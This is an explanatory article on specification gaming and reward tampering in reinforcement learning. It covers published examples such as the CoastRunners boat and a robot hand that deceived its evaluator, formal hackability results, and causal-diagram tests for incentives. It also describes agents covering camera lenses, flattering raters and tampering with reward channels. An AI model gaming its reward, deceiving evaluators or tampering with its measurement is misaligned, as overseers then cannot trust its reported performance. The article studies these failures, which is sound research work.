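# Specification Gaming and Mathematical Models of Agents That Control Their Own Reward Inputs

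## What it means for an agent to influence its own reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, which is a number. A designer chooses the reward so that a high total corresponds to doing a task well, such as points for winning a game or a person's rating of an answer. Some physical process has to compute and deliver the reward, and the agent often acts in the same world as that process. The agent may then earn a high reward without doing the task, which is generally called specification gaming or reward hacking. When the agent earns the reward by interfering with the process that produces it, researchers call this reward tampering or, in older writing, wireheading.

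### Rewards, policies and the standard model

Most of the theory starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a probability distribution over starting states, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

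An agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. If a run under π yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The expected return, J(π), is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Training searches for policies with a higher J.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

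The MDP framework assumes that the designer can assign rewards so that maximising them amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues question this assumption and distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward. The designer cares about the intended reward, which is what the agent would receive if the reward process measured the task correctly. The agent maximises the observed reward, which is the number it actually receives.

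The reward channel is the chain of parts between the world and the observed reward. Sensors gather information about the world, and the implemented reward function, a program or a trained model, turns that information into a number. People may supply the feedback that trains this function, or correct it later. The number then reaches the agent through some link, which includes the memory register that holds it. The observed reward can differ from the intended reward because of a problem at any of these points, but also when every part works as designed.

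### Gaming with the channel intact

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. In one case, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of lifting the block, the arm flipped it upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. By 2020 they had collected around 60 such behaviours.

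Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification for these cases, not the learning algorithm. To someone testing only how well an algorithm maximises a given score, the flipped block is a success. A weaker algorithm might never have found the trick, so a slight error in the reward can matter more as algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues also concede that no objective test separates such tricks from welcome surprises. Their example of a welcome surprise is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. It counts as welcome, and the flipped block does not, because of what the designers wanted.

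The best-known example of gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

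The researchers had chosen the wrong thing to count, but the boat did not interfere with the reward channel. The game counted the targets correctly and passed that count to the agent.

### Interfering with the channel

Everitt and colleagues describe tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process, and they distinguish two types. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. In input tampering, the agent falsifies the information that goes into the reward function without changing the function. They give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses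 it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

The distinction matters in practice because gaming and tampering have different remedies. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, a better reward model would in principle fix gaming, although whether this works in practice is "one of the biggest open questions". A more accurate model is little help against tampering, which bypasses or changes the model so that the agent's reward no longer depends on it as the designer intended.

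The older term, wireheading, comes from a 1969 Larry Niven story about people addicted to current from a wire in the brain, but the idea goes back to experiments on rats. In the early 1950s James Olds was a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University. According to *James Olds*, a memoir by Thompson (1999) for the US National Academy of Sciences, one of his electrodes missed its target in a rat's brain, and the rat kept returning to the part of the box where it had last received a shock. Olds then starved the rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of both arms and stimulation halfway down the right one. The rat stopped at the halfway point every time and never reached the food. Olds and Milner (1954) published the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

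Later experiments let the rats stimulate themselves. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a set-up in which pressing a pedal closed a circuit through the electrode. After the first hour in the box, rats that got nothing for pressing the pedal pressed it about five times an hour or less. Rats with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus often pressed it around 5,000 times an hour.

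Writers on AI tend to retell this in a stronger form. Everitt and colleagues, for example, write that the rats forgot both food and sleep. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of later work on brain stimulation, confirms that rats pursue the current in preference to food and water. But the claim about sleep needs correcting, because one of Olds's rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept, then resumed at the same rate. The effect also depended on the electrode's position. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, further forward in the brain, pressed about 1,000 times whether it had one hour a day or the full 24.

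The experiment is an incomplete model of tampering because the experimenters implanted the electrode and built the pedal. It shows that an animal will use a direct route to reward when one is available, but not whether a learner would find or build such a route unaided.

### The same words for different things

Researchers define reward hacking, gaming and tampering in incompatible ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering. Krakovna and colleagues classify tampering as a type of specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering in their introduction, but later describe input tampering as a specific type of gaming. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call its boundary with gaming "somewhat imprecise". A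 workshop version, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gives the same definition under the name reward gaming.

The term "wireheading" is even more confusing. Everitt and colleagues report that it has been used for interference with the reward program or its output. Africa and Ting (2026) use it in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* to mean tampering with the observation channel, which is roughly the other half of the subject. It is least confusing to use "specification gaming" for every route to an undeserved score, and "reward tampering" only for routes that involve interfering with the channel.

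### Hard cases

Even with fixed definitions, the line between reward hacking and wireheading can be hard to draw. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Africa and Ting list this as reward hacking, as opposed to wireheading. But under the test that Everitt and colleagues propose, it seems to count as input tampering. The test defines tampering as any change, beyond the range the designer intended, in the relation between the features that matter for the task (is the object in the hand?) and the information that the reward function receives. They restrict the test to task-relevant features because a camera always shows whatever is in front of it, even when an agent holds a picture up to the lens.

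By this standard, the hovering hand looks much like the picture at the lens, because an image of a grasp is no longer evidence of a grasp. However, nobody altered the camera, and a working hand sometimes has to pass in front of it. The accounts also differ over what the hand deceived. Krakovna and colleagues say it deceived the human evaluator, while Skalse and colleagues say it deceived the reward model. If the evaluator's mistaken judgement was then used to train the reward model, the hovering also corrupted the feedback, which is arguably reward function tampering.

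An agent that turns its head changes the information its camera provides about the task. Everitt and colleagues use this as their example of permissible variation, since any designer of a mobile robot expects it. But if a cleaning robot's reward falls as more dirt comes into view, the robot could keep its reward high by facing a blank wall all day. Most people would call that tampering, or something close to it, even though the movement is the same. Whether the movement counts as tampering depends on the range of camera positions the designer had in mind.

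A system might also flatter the person who rates it. If the rater has always enjoyed praise and gives higher marks to answers that contain it, the system is exploiting a flaw in the measure, as the boat did. But if weeks of flattery wear down the rater's judgement, the system has changed part of the reward channel, because the rater belongs to that channel. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction in a related example, a traffic system that can raise its score by giving useful directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. They point out that every specification exists physically somewhere, whether as a file on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and that an agent in the real world may be able to affect it.

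### Why a Markov decision process cannot settle the question

One might hope that the formal model would decide such cases. It does not, and a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid shows why. Here the reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is a setting that equals −1 or +1. Two special tiles on the grid control the settings, and each setting flips when the agent stands on its tile. The designer wants diamonds only, so the correct values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An agent that maximises the observed reward will switch both to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds alike.

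In the MDP, the two settings are part of the state of the world, like the position of a rock, and the reward is a fixed function of that enlarged state. Stepping on a tile and pushing a diamond into the goal area both lead to states with higher reward. A human reader would clearly see the first as tampering, but nothing in the MDP's states, actions, probabilities and rewards identifies it as such.

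Everitt and colleagues conclude that reward function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". Someone must add an interpretation that identifies the tiles, not the rocks, as the implemented reward function, and the conditions under which the designer expects that function to match the intended one. In this grid, the conditions are that the agent stays off the tiles and does not bypass the user, a cell that resets the settings to their correct values when visited.

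Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the opposite direction. If the state captures the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalise every form of it, and what looked like tampering is then another case of a badly written reward function. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) object to the underlying assumption that the agent's feedback is secure, and propose a Corrupt Feedback MDP, in which the agent can corrupt the process that produces the feedback.

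More elaborate models also leave the choice to the modeller. Africa and Ting, for example, call an action task-focused if it affects the agent's observations only through the state of the world, and they place wireheading among the remaining actions. Taping over a camera lens counts as wireheading if the model's state leaves out the condition of the lens, because the action then affects the observation directly. If the state includes the condition of the lens, the same action works through the state and counts as task-focused.

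So whether an action counts as "tampering" depends on someone's description of which parts of the system are meant for measurement and how they should behave. The concept is not fully objective, but it is still useful, just as the concept of fraud is useful to an auditor even though it depends on knowing which documents are the accounts.

### When is a proxy reward hackable?

A broader question needs no such account: can a better score on one reward go with a worse score on another? Skalse and colleagues build their definition on it. Take an environment, a set of policies, and two reward functions R₁ and R₂ with expected returns J₁ and J₂. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

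J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A true reward R₁ and the proxy R₂ that the agent maximises are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy pays 1 for the attic and nothing for the others. Two policies are enough to show the problem:

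| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the first policy above the second and the true reward ranks them the other way, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy instead rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true reward's ordering of any two of the eight policies that fix which rooms to clean, so the new pair is unhackable on that set of policies.

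That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, while another tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy return from 0 to ½ but lowers the true return from 1 to ½.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Over the set of all stationary policies (those that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return. Their abstract mentions only the second possibility, and people often repeat the result in that shortened form.

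A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so the return is linear in the counts. If each policy is a point in the space of visit counts, policies with equal return lie on parallel flat sheets. When two rewards rank policies differently, either their sheets tilt differently or their returns increase in opposite directions. Any region of policies with some volume then contains a pair that the two rewards rank differently.

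A short proof works for policies that can also use memory of the past. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant across policies. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Let π_λ choose between these two policies at the start, taking the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise, and follow its choice throughout. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the return increases linearly under each reward. Any policy π therefore has the same return as π_α under the first reward, for some α, and the same return as π_β under the second, for some β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between π_α and π_β would have a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, contrary to the assumption. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking.

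The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets have volume. However, a finite set of policies always admits unhackable pairs that are neither equivalent nor trivial, as long as it contains two policies with different visit counts. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a plain-language Alignment Forum summary of the paper, plays down this result because the proxies can be tiny perturbations of the true reward and are unlikely to be useful in practice.

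Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition of unhackability is very strict. It treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and true rewards alike, so a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no training run would find that policy. Unhackability guarantees that no hacking will occur, but hackability is, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking".

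*Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the condition as too restrictive and argues for a threshold on the true reward instead. In the version in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition applies to the policy at the end of the search, rather than to every pair of policies along the way as the older one does. It seems more useful for judging a particular training run.

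Neither definition depends on how a policy obtains its proxy return. Let R₁ be the intended reward and R₂ the observed reward, with the reward machinery included in the state. The circling boat's policy then has a high J₂ and a low J₁, and a policy that overwrites the stored score can have exactly the same values. A designer would want to fix the first with a better scoring rule and the second by cutting off the agent's influence on the score. Telling the two apart requires a model of how actions affect reward. Causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows for causes and for available information, provide such a model.

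## How to tell whether an agent has an incentive to control a variable

Suppose a robot's reward depends on what its camera reports. The robot can clean the room, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or cover the lens, after which the camera always reports "clean". The reward is 1 for a "clean" report and 0 otherwise. The room stays dirty unless the robot cleans it. Cleaning therefore gives an average reward of 0.8 and covering the lens gives 1, so a reward-maximising robot covers the lens. The incentive to control the lens is obvious in an example this small, but for larger systems researchers want a test that identifies such variables without first working out the best policy.

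### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its decision nodes represent the agent's choices, its utility nodes represent the quantities whose total the agent maximises, and its chance nodes represent the other variables. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means that the variable at its tail directly affects the variable at its head. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it chooses. The arrows cannot form a cycle.

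The robot's diagram has two routes from decision to reward:

decision → lens → report → reward

decision → room → report → reward

The robot chooses without observing anything, so no arrow enters its decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with such an arrow. A program recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its utility is the person's fitness. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker. The program observes the step count but not the activity, so a dotted arrow runs from the step count to the decision.

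Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has optimised it for some objective.

### Structural causal influence models

A diagram shows which variables affect which, but not how, so it isn't enough to calculate a reward. A structural causal influence model adds a function for each chance and utility node, which computes the node's value from its direct causes. It also adds a set of background, or exogenous, variables with a probability distribution. These variables are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness in the model.

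The model of the robot needs only one background variable, whether an attempt at cleaning would succeed. It is "yes" with probability 0.8. The room is clean if the robot chooses to clean and the attempt would succeed. The lens is covered if the robot chooses to cover it. The report is "clean" if the lens is covered or the room is clean.

The agent's policy π supplies the function for the decision node, which the model otherwise leaves unspecified. The policy takes what the agent observes, plus a private random number if the agent randomises, and returns a decision. With the policy included, the model is an ordinary structural causal model of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, and we can use it to compute what would have happened if something had been different. We keep the background variables as they were, change one thing, and recompute everything downstream. If X is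 any variable and d a decision, X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d.

### Value of control

One way to ask whether an agent has a motive to control a variable is to ask what it would gain from setting that variable at will. In *Agent Incentives*, a variable X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g].

E_π[U] is the expected total utility under policy π. g is any new function for X that uses the same inputs as the old one, and U_g is the total utility after the replacement. The left side is the highest expected utility the agent can get with X's current function, and the right side is the highest it could get if it could also choose how X behaves.

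Everitt and colleagues (2019) call this an intervention incentive and give a test for it that needs only the graph. The graph allows an incentive to control X if, after every dotted arrow that cannot help the agent decide is removed, a directed path (one that follows the arrows forward) still leads from X to a utility node. In the calorie example, suppose the program also sees an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so its arrow is removed. This breaks the estimate's only path to fitness, so the program has no incentive to control the estimate.

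Value of control is a poor measure of incentives for two reasons. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object that it covers events the agent cannot bring about. By this measure, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even when none of its moves could bring that about. The measure can also miss a variable that the agent already controls. In the camera example, the lens has zero value of control because the agent already earns the maximum reward of 1 by covering it, so more control over the lens could not increase the reward.

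### The instrumental control incentive

Carey and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent's decision affects its utility through X. If it does, they say the agent has a control incentive, which *Agent Incentives* renames an instrumental control incentive.

The definition relies on a nested counterfactual, U_{X_d}. Here X_d is the value X would have had under some alternative decision d, and U_{X_d} is the utility that results if X is set to X_d while the agent's actual decision still has all its other effects. The alternative decision therefore affects the utility only through X.

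There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, the agent can find itself in some situation pa, with some alternative decision d available, such that

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

Here "pa" is short for "parents", the nodes with arrows into the decision. It stands for one combination of their values that the agent might observe, and that combination must have a probability above zero. The robot observes nothing, so pa can be omitted in its case.

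The table gives the robot's expected reward when the room responds to one decision and the lens to another.

| Room responds to | Lens responds to | Reward if cleaning succeeds with probability 0.8 | Reward if cleaning always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Cover | 1 | 1 |
| Cover | Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Clean | 0.8 | 1 |
| Clean | Cover | 1 | 1 |

When cleaning succeeds with probability 0.8, the only optimal policy is to cover the lens (the first row). If the robot had chosen the alternative d, "clean", the lens would have been open. The definition tests what happens to the reward if the lens is open but the room stays dirty, as it does when the robot spends its time on the lens. The camera would then show a dirty room, and the reward would fall from 1 to 0. Because the two sides of the definition differ, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the lens.

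By the same calculation, the robot has no incentive to control the room. If the room were in the state that cleaning would have produced and the lens stayed covered, the reward would still be 1. The dirty room, which its designer would mind, is a side effect. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), defines a separate impact incentive for such cases. It exists when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. With cleaning as the baseline, the robot has an impact incentive on the room.

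### Reading the incentive off the graph

Calculations like these require the functions and probabilities, which designers of real systems rarely know. *Agent Incentives* gives a test that uses only the graph's arrows. A graph "admits" an incentive on X if at least one choice of functions and probabilities for that graph produces one. The paper proves that a graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

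Soundness, one half of the theorem, is the claim that there is no incentive to control X if no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either no directed path leads from the decision to X or none leads from X to any utility node, since two such paths could be joined. In the first case, the decision does not affect X. With the background variables held fixed, X_d equals X for every d, so forcing X to take the value X_d changes nothing. In the second case, X does not affect any utility, so changing X leaves the total the same. Either way, U_{X_d} equals U for every setting of the background variables. The two expectations are therefore equal under every policy, not only the optimal ones, so there is no incentive.

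In the robot's diagram, for example, the weather might affect the quality of the camera's image, but the robot's decision cannot affect the weather. The robot's wheels might scuff the floor, but scuffs cannot affect the reward if the camera does not detect them. The robot therefore cannot have an instrumental control incentive on either variable, whatever the probabilities and reward values are.

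The other half of the result, completeness, is that wherever a path exists, some model with that graph has the incentive. The proof constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the node before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X is instead given the value it would have under decision 0, while the decision itself stays at 1, the nodes after X copy the 0 and the utility falls from 1 to 0. A test that uses only the graph therefore cannot rule out the incentive for any more variables.

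### What a path leaves open

A path in the diagram does not show that a particular system has the incentive. The room lies on a path in the robot's diagram, but the robot has no incentive to control it. The robot can also lose its incentive to control the lens without any change to the graph. If cleaning always succeeds, as in the last column of the table, cleaning and covering both earn 1, so both are optimal. A robot that always cleans would still earn 1 if the lens responded as though the robot had chosen "cover". The definition requires a difference in reward under every optimal policy, and always cleaning is an optimal policy that produces no difference. The robot might still cover the lens, but doing so earns no more than cleaning.

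The size of the difference is a poor measure of how much the agent would gain. If cleaning succeeds with probability 0.999, covering the lens earns only 0.001 more on average than cleaning, yet the counterfactual reward drops from 1 to 0.

The incentive also doesn't guarantee that the agent will interfere. Suppose covering the lens takes effort that reduces the robot's reward by 0.3. Cleaning is now the better choice, at 0.8 against 0.7. But if the alternative decision to cover acted only through the lens, the robot would avoid this reduction, and its reward would rise from 0.8 to 1. The two sides differ, so by the definition there is an incentive on the lens, even though the robot leaves it alone. The definition tests whether influence through the lens would change the reward if everything else stayed the same. When the decision has other effects, such as the effort here, the agent's best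 policy can ignore the variable.

Carey concludes that the graphical tests can rule an incentive out but can otherwise show only that one is possible. He adds that nobody has established how often a path comes with a real incentive. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that almost every choice of probabilities makes connected variables statistically dependent, and a similar proof may be possible for incentives. The room example suggests why this is plausible. The agent has no incentive to control the room only because the covered camera's report doesn't depend on it at all. If a little light got past the cover, the report would depend slightly on the room and the incentive would return. Such a proof would not show how strong the incentives are, because that depends on the numbers.

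### More than one decision

The theorem covers only diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a Markov decision process. If an analyst instead treats each step as a separate decision, the incentives at one step depend on what the agent does at the others.

Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens only on the combination 9, 9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial. If it sets the first dial to 8, the lock will stay shut whatever it does next, so it has no such incentive. Carey therefore distinguishes four claims: that the incentive exists under all policies, under all optimal policies, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. Each claim implies the next, so refuting the last refutes them all. When a single agent makes many decisions, an analyst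 can still do this with the single-decision test by treating every decision except the one of interest as a chance node. If no path runs from that decision through the variable to a utility node, none of the four claims holds.

When there are several agents, one agent may be able to influence a variable even if the graph has no path for that influence, because another player can observe the agent's policy and react to it. Carey leaves a full treatment of this case to later work.

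*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models with limits on what the agent may choose, such as a consumer who cannot spend more than she has. It also allows inputs with no stated distribution, which lets a modeller join small models into larger ones or take a large one apart. Repeating such a model each period, with a discount variable, gives a structural causal decision process. This process can include the way an agent forms its memories, so it does not have to assume that the agent updates its beliefs rationally. This matters for incentive analysis because a real learner has limited memory and computation, while the instrumental control incentive is defined by what optimal policies do. But Benthall and Lujan designed the framework mainly for economic modelling, and so far it covers only one agent.

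### Getting the graph right

All these results assume that the analyst has drawn the correct causal graph, and watching the system run may not be enough to find it. Because the robot's lens always does what the robot decides, someone who only watched the robot could leave out the arrow from the lens to the report and draw one from the decision straight to the report. The two diagrams predict the same observations under every policy, but only the one with the arrow from the lens to the report admits an incentive on the lens. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* uses a similar pair of diagrams to show that older definitions of a causal influence diagram are too weak, because they would accept both. To tell the two apart, someone has to cover the lens while the robot is cleaning.

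*Agent Incentives* points out that developers can know many of the graph's arrows because their own design choices determine them, such as which signals feed the reward program. But a single fixed graph is a poor description of a world in which causal relationships change over time. Carey also notes that an analyst with plenty of experimental data may not need the graph, because the data can answer some safety questions directly.

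A harder problem is where to draw the boundary of the agent. Carey, who credits the example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers a Q-learner, a reinforcement learning program that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the next state of the world lies on a path from decision to reward and admits an incentive. The modeller could instead treat only the inner routine that picks the highest estimate as the agent. That routine's utility is the estimate itself, which is available before the action affects the world. The next state then comes after the utility, as a side effect, and the diagram no longer shows an incentive to control it. The program behaves the same way under both models. If the camera robot were a Q-learner, it would still cover the lens,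 even though the second diagram would show no incentive to do so.

### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to replace the modeller's judgement with experiments. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

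In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese 70 percent of the time if it chooses right and 30 percent if it chooses left. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these figures swap, and the mouse starts choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change.

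Kenton and colleagues record such changes by pairing each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism of its position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of its utility is the cheese's tendency to be on one side. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, varies one of them, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other changes. The decision rule changes with both the slipperiness of the ice and the cheese's tendency, so it receives an arrow from each.

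Further experiments distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. The mouse adapts to the location of the cheese because getting the cheese is valuable in itself, which makes getting the cheese a utility node. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops adapting to anything. It had been adapting because of what its choice brought about, so the choice is a decision node.

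Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent.
- Every agent responds optimally to every intervention.
- Agents break ties between equally good rules in a fixed order.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions adapt for the sake of later effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

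They consider the first assumption the most restrictive. The procedure merges a human and a robot assistant into a single agent when they share one utility, and it can fail to recognise a decision when two agents each affect only the other's utility. For trained systems, the second assumption seems at least as restrictive, because a learner that adapts slowly or badly will appear not to pursue things that it does pursue.

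The definition also generally excludes a trained reinforcement learning policy, which is usually frozen and would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects. The policy and its training process together do count as an agent, because retraining in a changed world would have produced a different policy. A thermostat and its designers form an agent in the same sense. An incentive found this way therefore describes what training rewards, which the resulting policy may not pursue in a new environment.

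The procedure does help with the boundary problem. Christiano had also raised the case of a system in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. A plausible diagram treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its utility. In that diagram, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world or the reward, although the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both. Running the experiments on the underlying system identifies two agents, so an analyst would know that the single-agent theorem does not apply. If the analyst includes fewer variables, the experiments identify one agent with the expected incentives on state and reward.

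But the analyst still chooses the variables, and that choice affects which ones count as decisions or utilities. If the analyst omits a utility node, the procedure labels its direct causes as utilities. In the camera example, if the reward were left out, the procedure would label the report as the robot's utility. Carey adds that the results still depend on which variables the analyst regards as mechanisms.

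*Discovering Agents* also identifies a case that the path test misses. A mechanism that belongs to no decision may depend on another mechanism, as when developers fit a recommender's model of its users to data on how those users react. The ordinary diagram does not show this dependence, so a system can adapt to a variable that lies on no path from its decision to its utility. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism outside the decisions depends on another mechanism.

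### From incentives to intentions

An instrumental control incentive concerns all optimal policies, and it can exist for a variable that the agent leaves alone. Courts and philosophers more often ask why an agent acted as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the intention behind an action. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were guaranteed anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car's destruction were guaranteed anyway.

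The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂. It looks for a set of variables Y, and for each of them a set of background settings, such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed to the values it has under π in those settings].

The set of variables and the sets of settings must both be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails if anything is removed from them. This excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

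Under this definition, when the alternative is cleaning, the robot that covers its lens does so intentionally only in the 20 percent of cases where cleaning would fail. If the lens were guaranteed to be covered anyway, cleaning would earn a reward of 1, as much as covering does. That guarantee is needed only when cleaning would fail, because otherwise the camera would report "clean" regardless. The robot that cleans because covering carries a penalty of 0.3 has no intention concerning the lens, even though it has an instrumental control incentive on it.

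Carey calls this additive intent because the test adds the better policy's effect on a variable to the worse policy and checks whether the worse policy then does as well. His subtractive version removes that effect from the better policy and checks whether it then does no better than the worse one. A robot that covers its lens earns 0 if the lens is forced open, which is less than the 0.8 from cleaning, so it has subtractive intent too. Subtractive intent is closer to the instrumental control incentive, which also starts from the optimal policy but requires only some difference in utility. The same path test applies to both forms of intent and to the instrumental control incentive, so a missing path rules out all three.

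Unlike an incentive, an intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues borrow the example of Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else. Their definition therefore uses a model of the agent's beliefs, and they prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that its decision causes in that model. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner lacked this property. Under it, a video recommender could count as intending that a viewer fall asleep with the app running, even if the recommender had no influence over that.

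Nobody can read a trained network's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test that fixes the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their belief-based definition if the system responds optimally to every intervention and never switches policy without a strict gain. They apply it to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. An agent trained only on such levels kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, changed course to get the coin, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

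They ran the test on GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by changing its prompts. In one prompt, a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Because the answer changed once help was coming, the test counts getting help to the user as an intended outcome of the first answer. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew the model's attention to what the text was about. Fixing an outcome by mentioning it in a prompt also changes what the model has read, so the test cannot separate the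 effect of the fixed outcome from the effect of the added words.

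## Agents that can change their reward function

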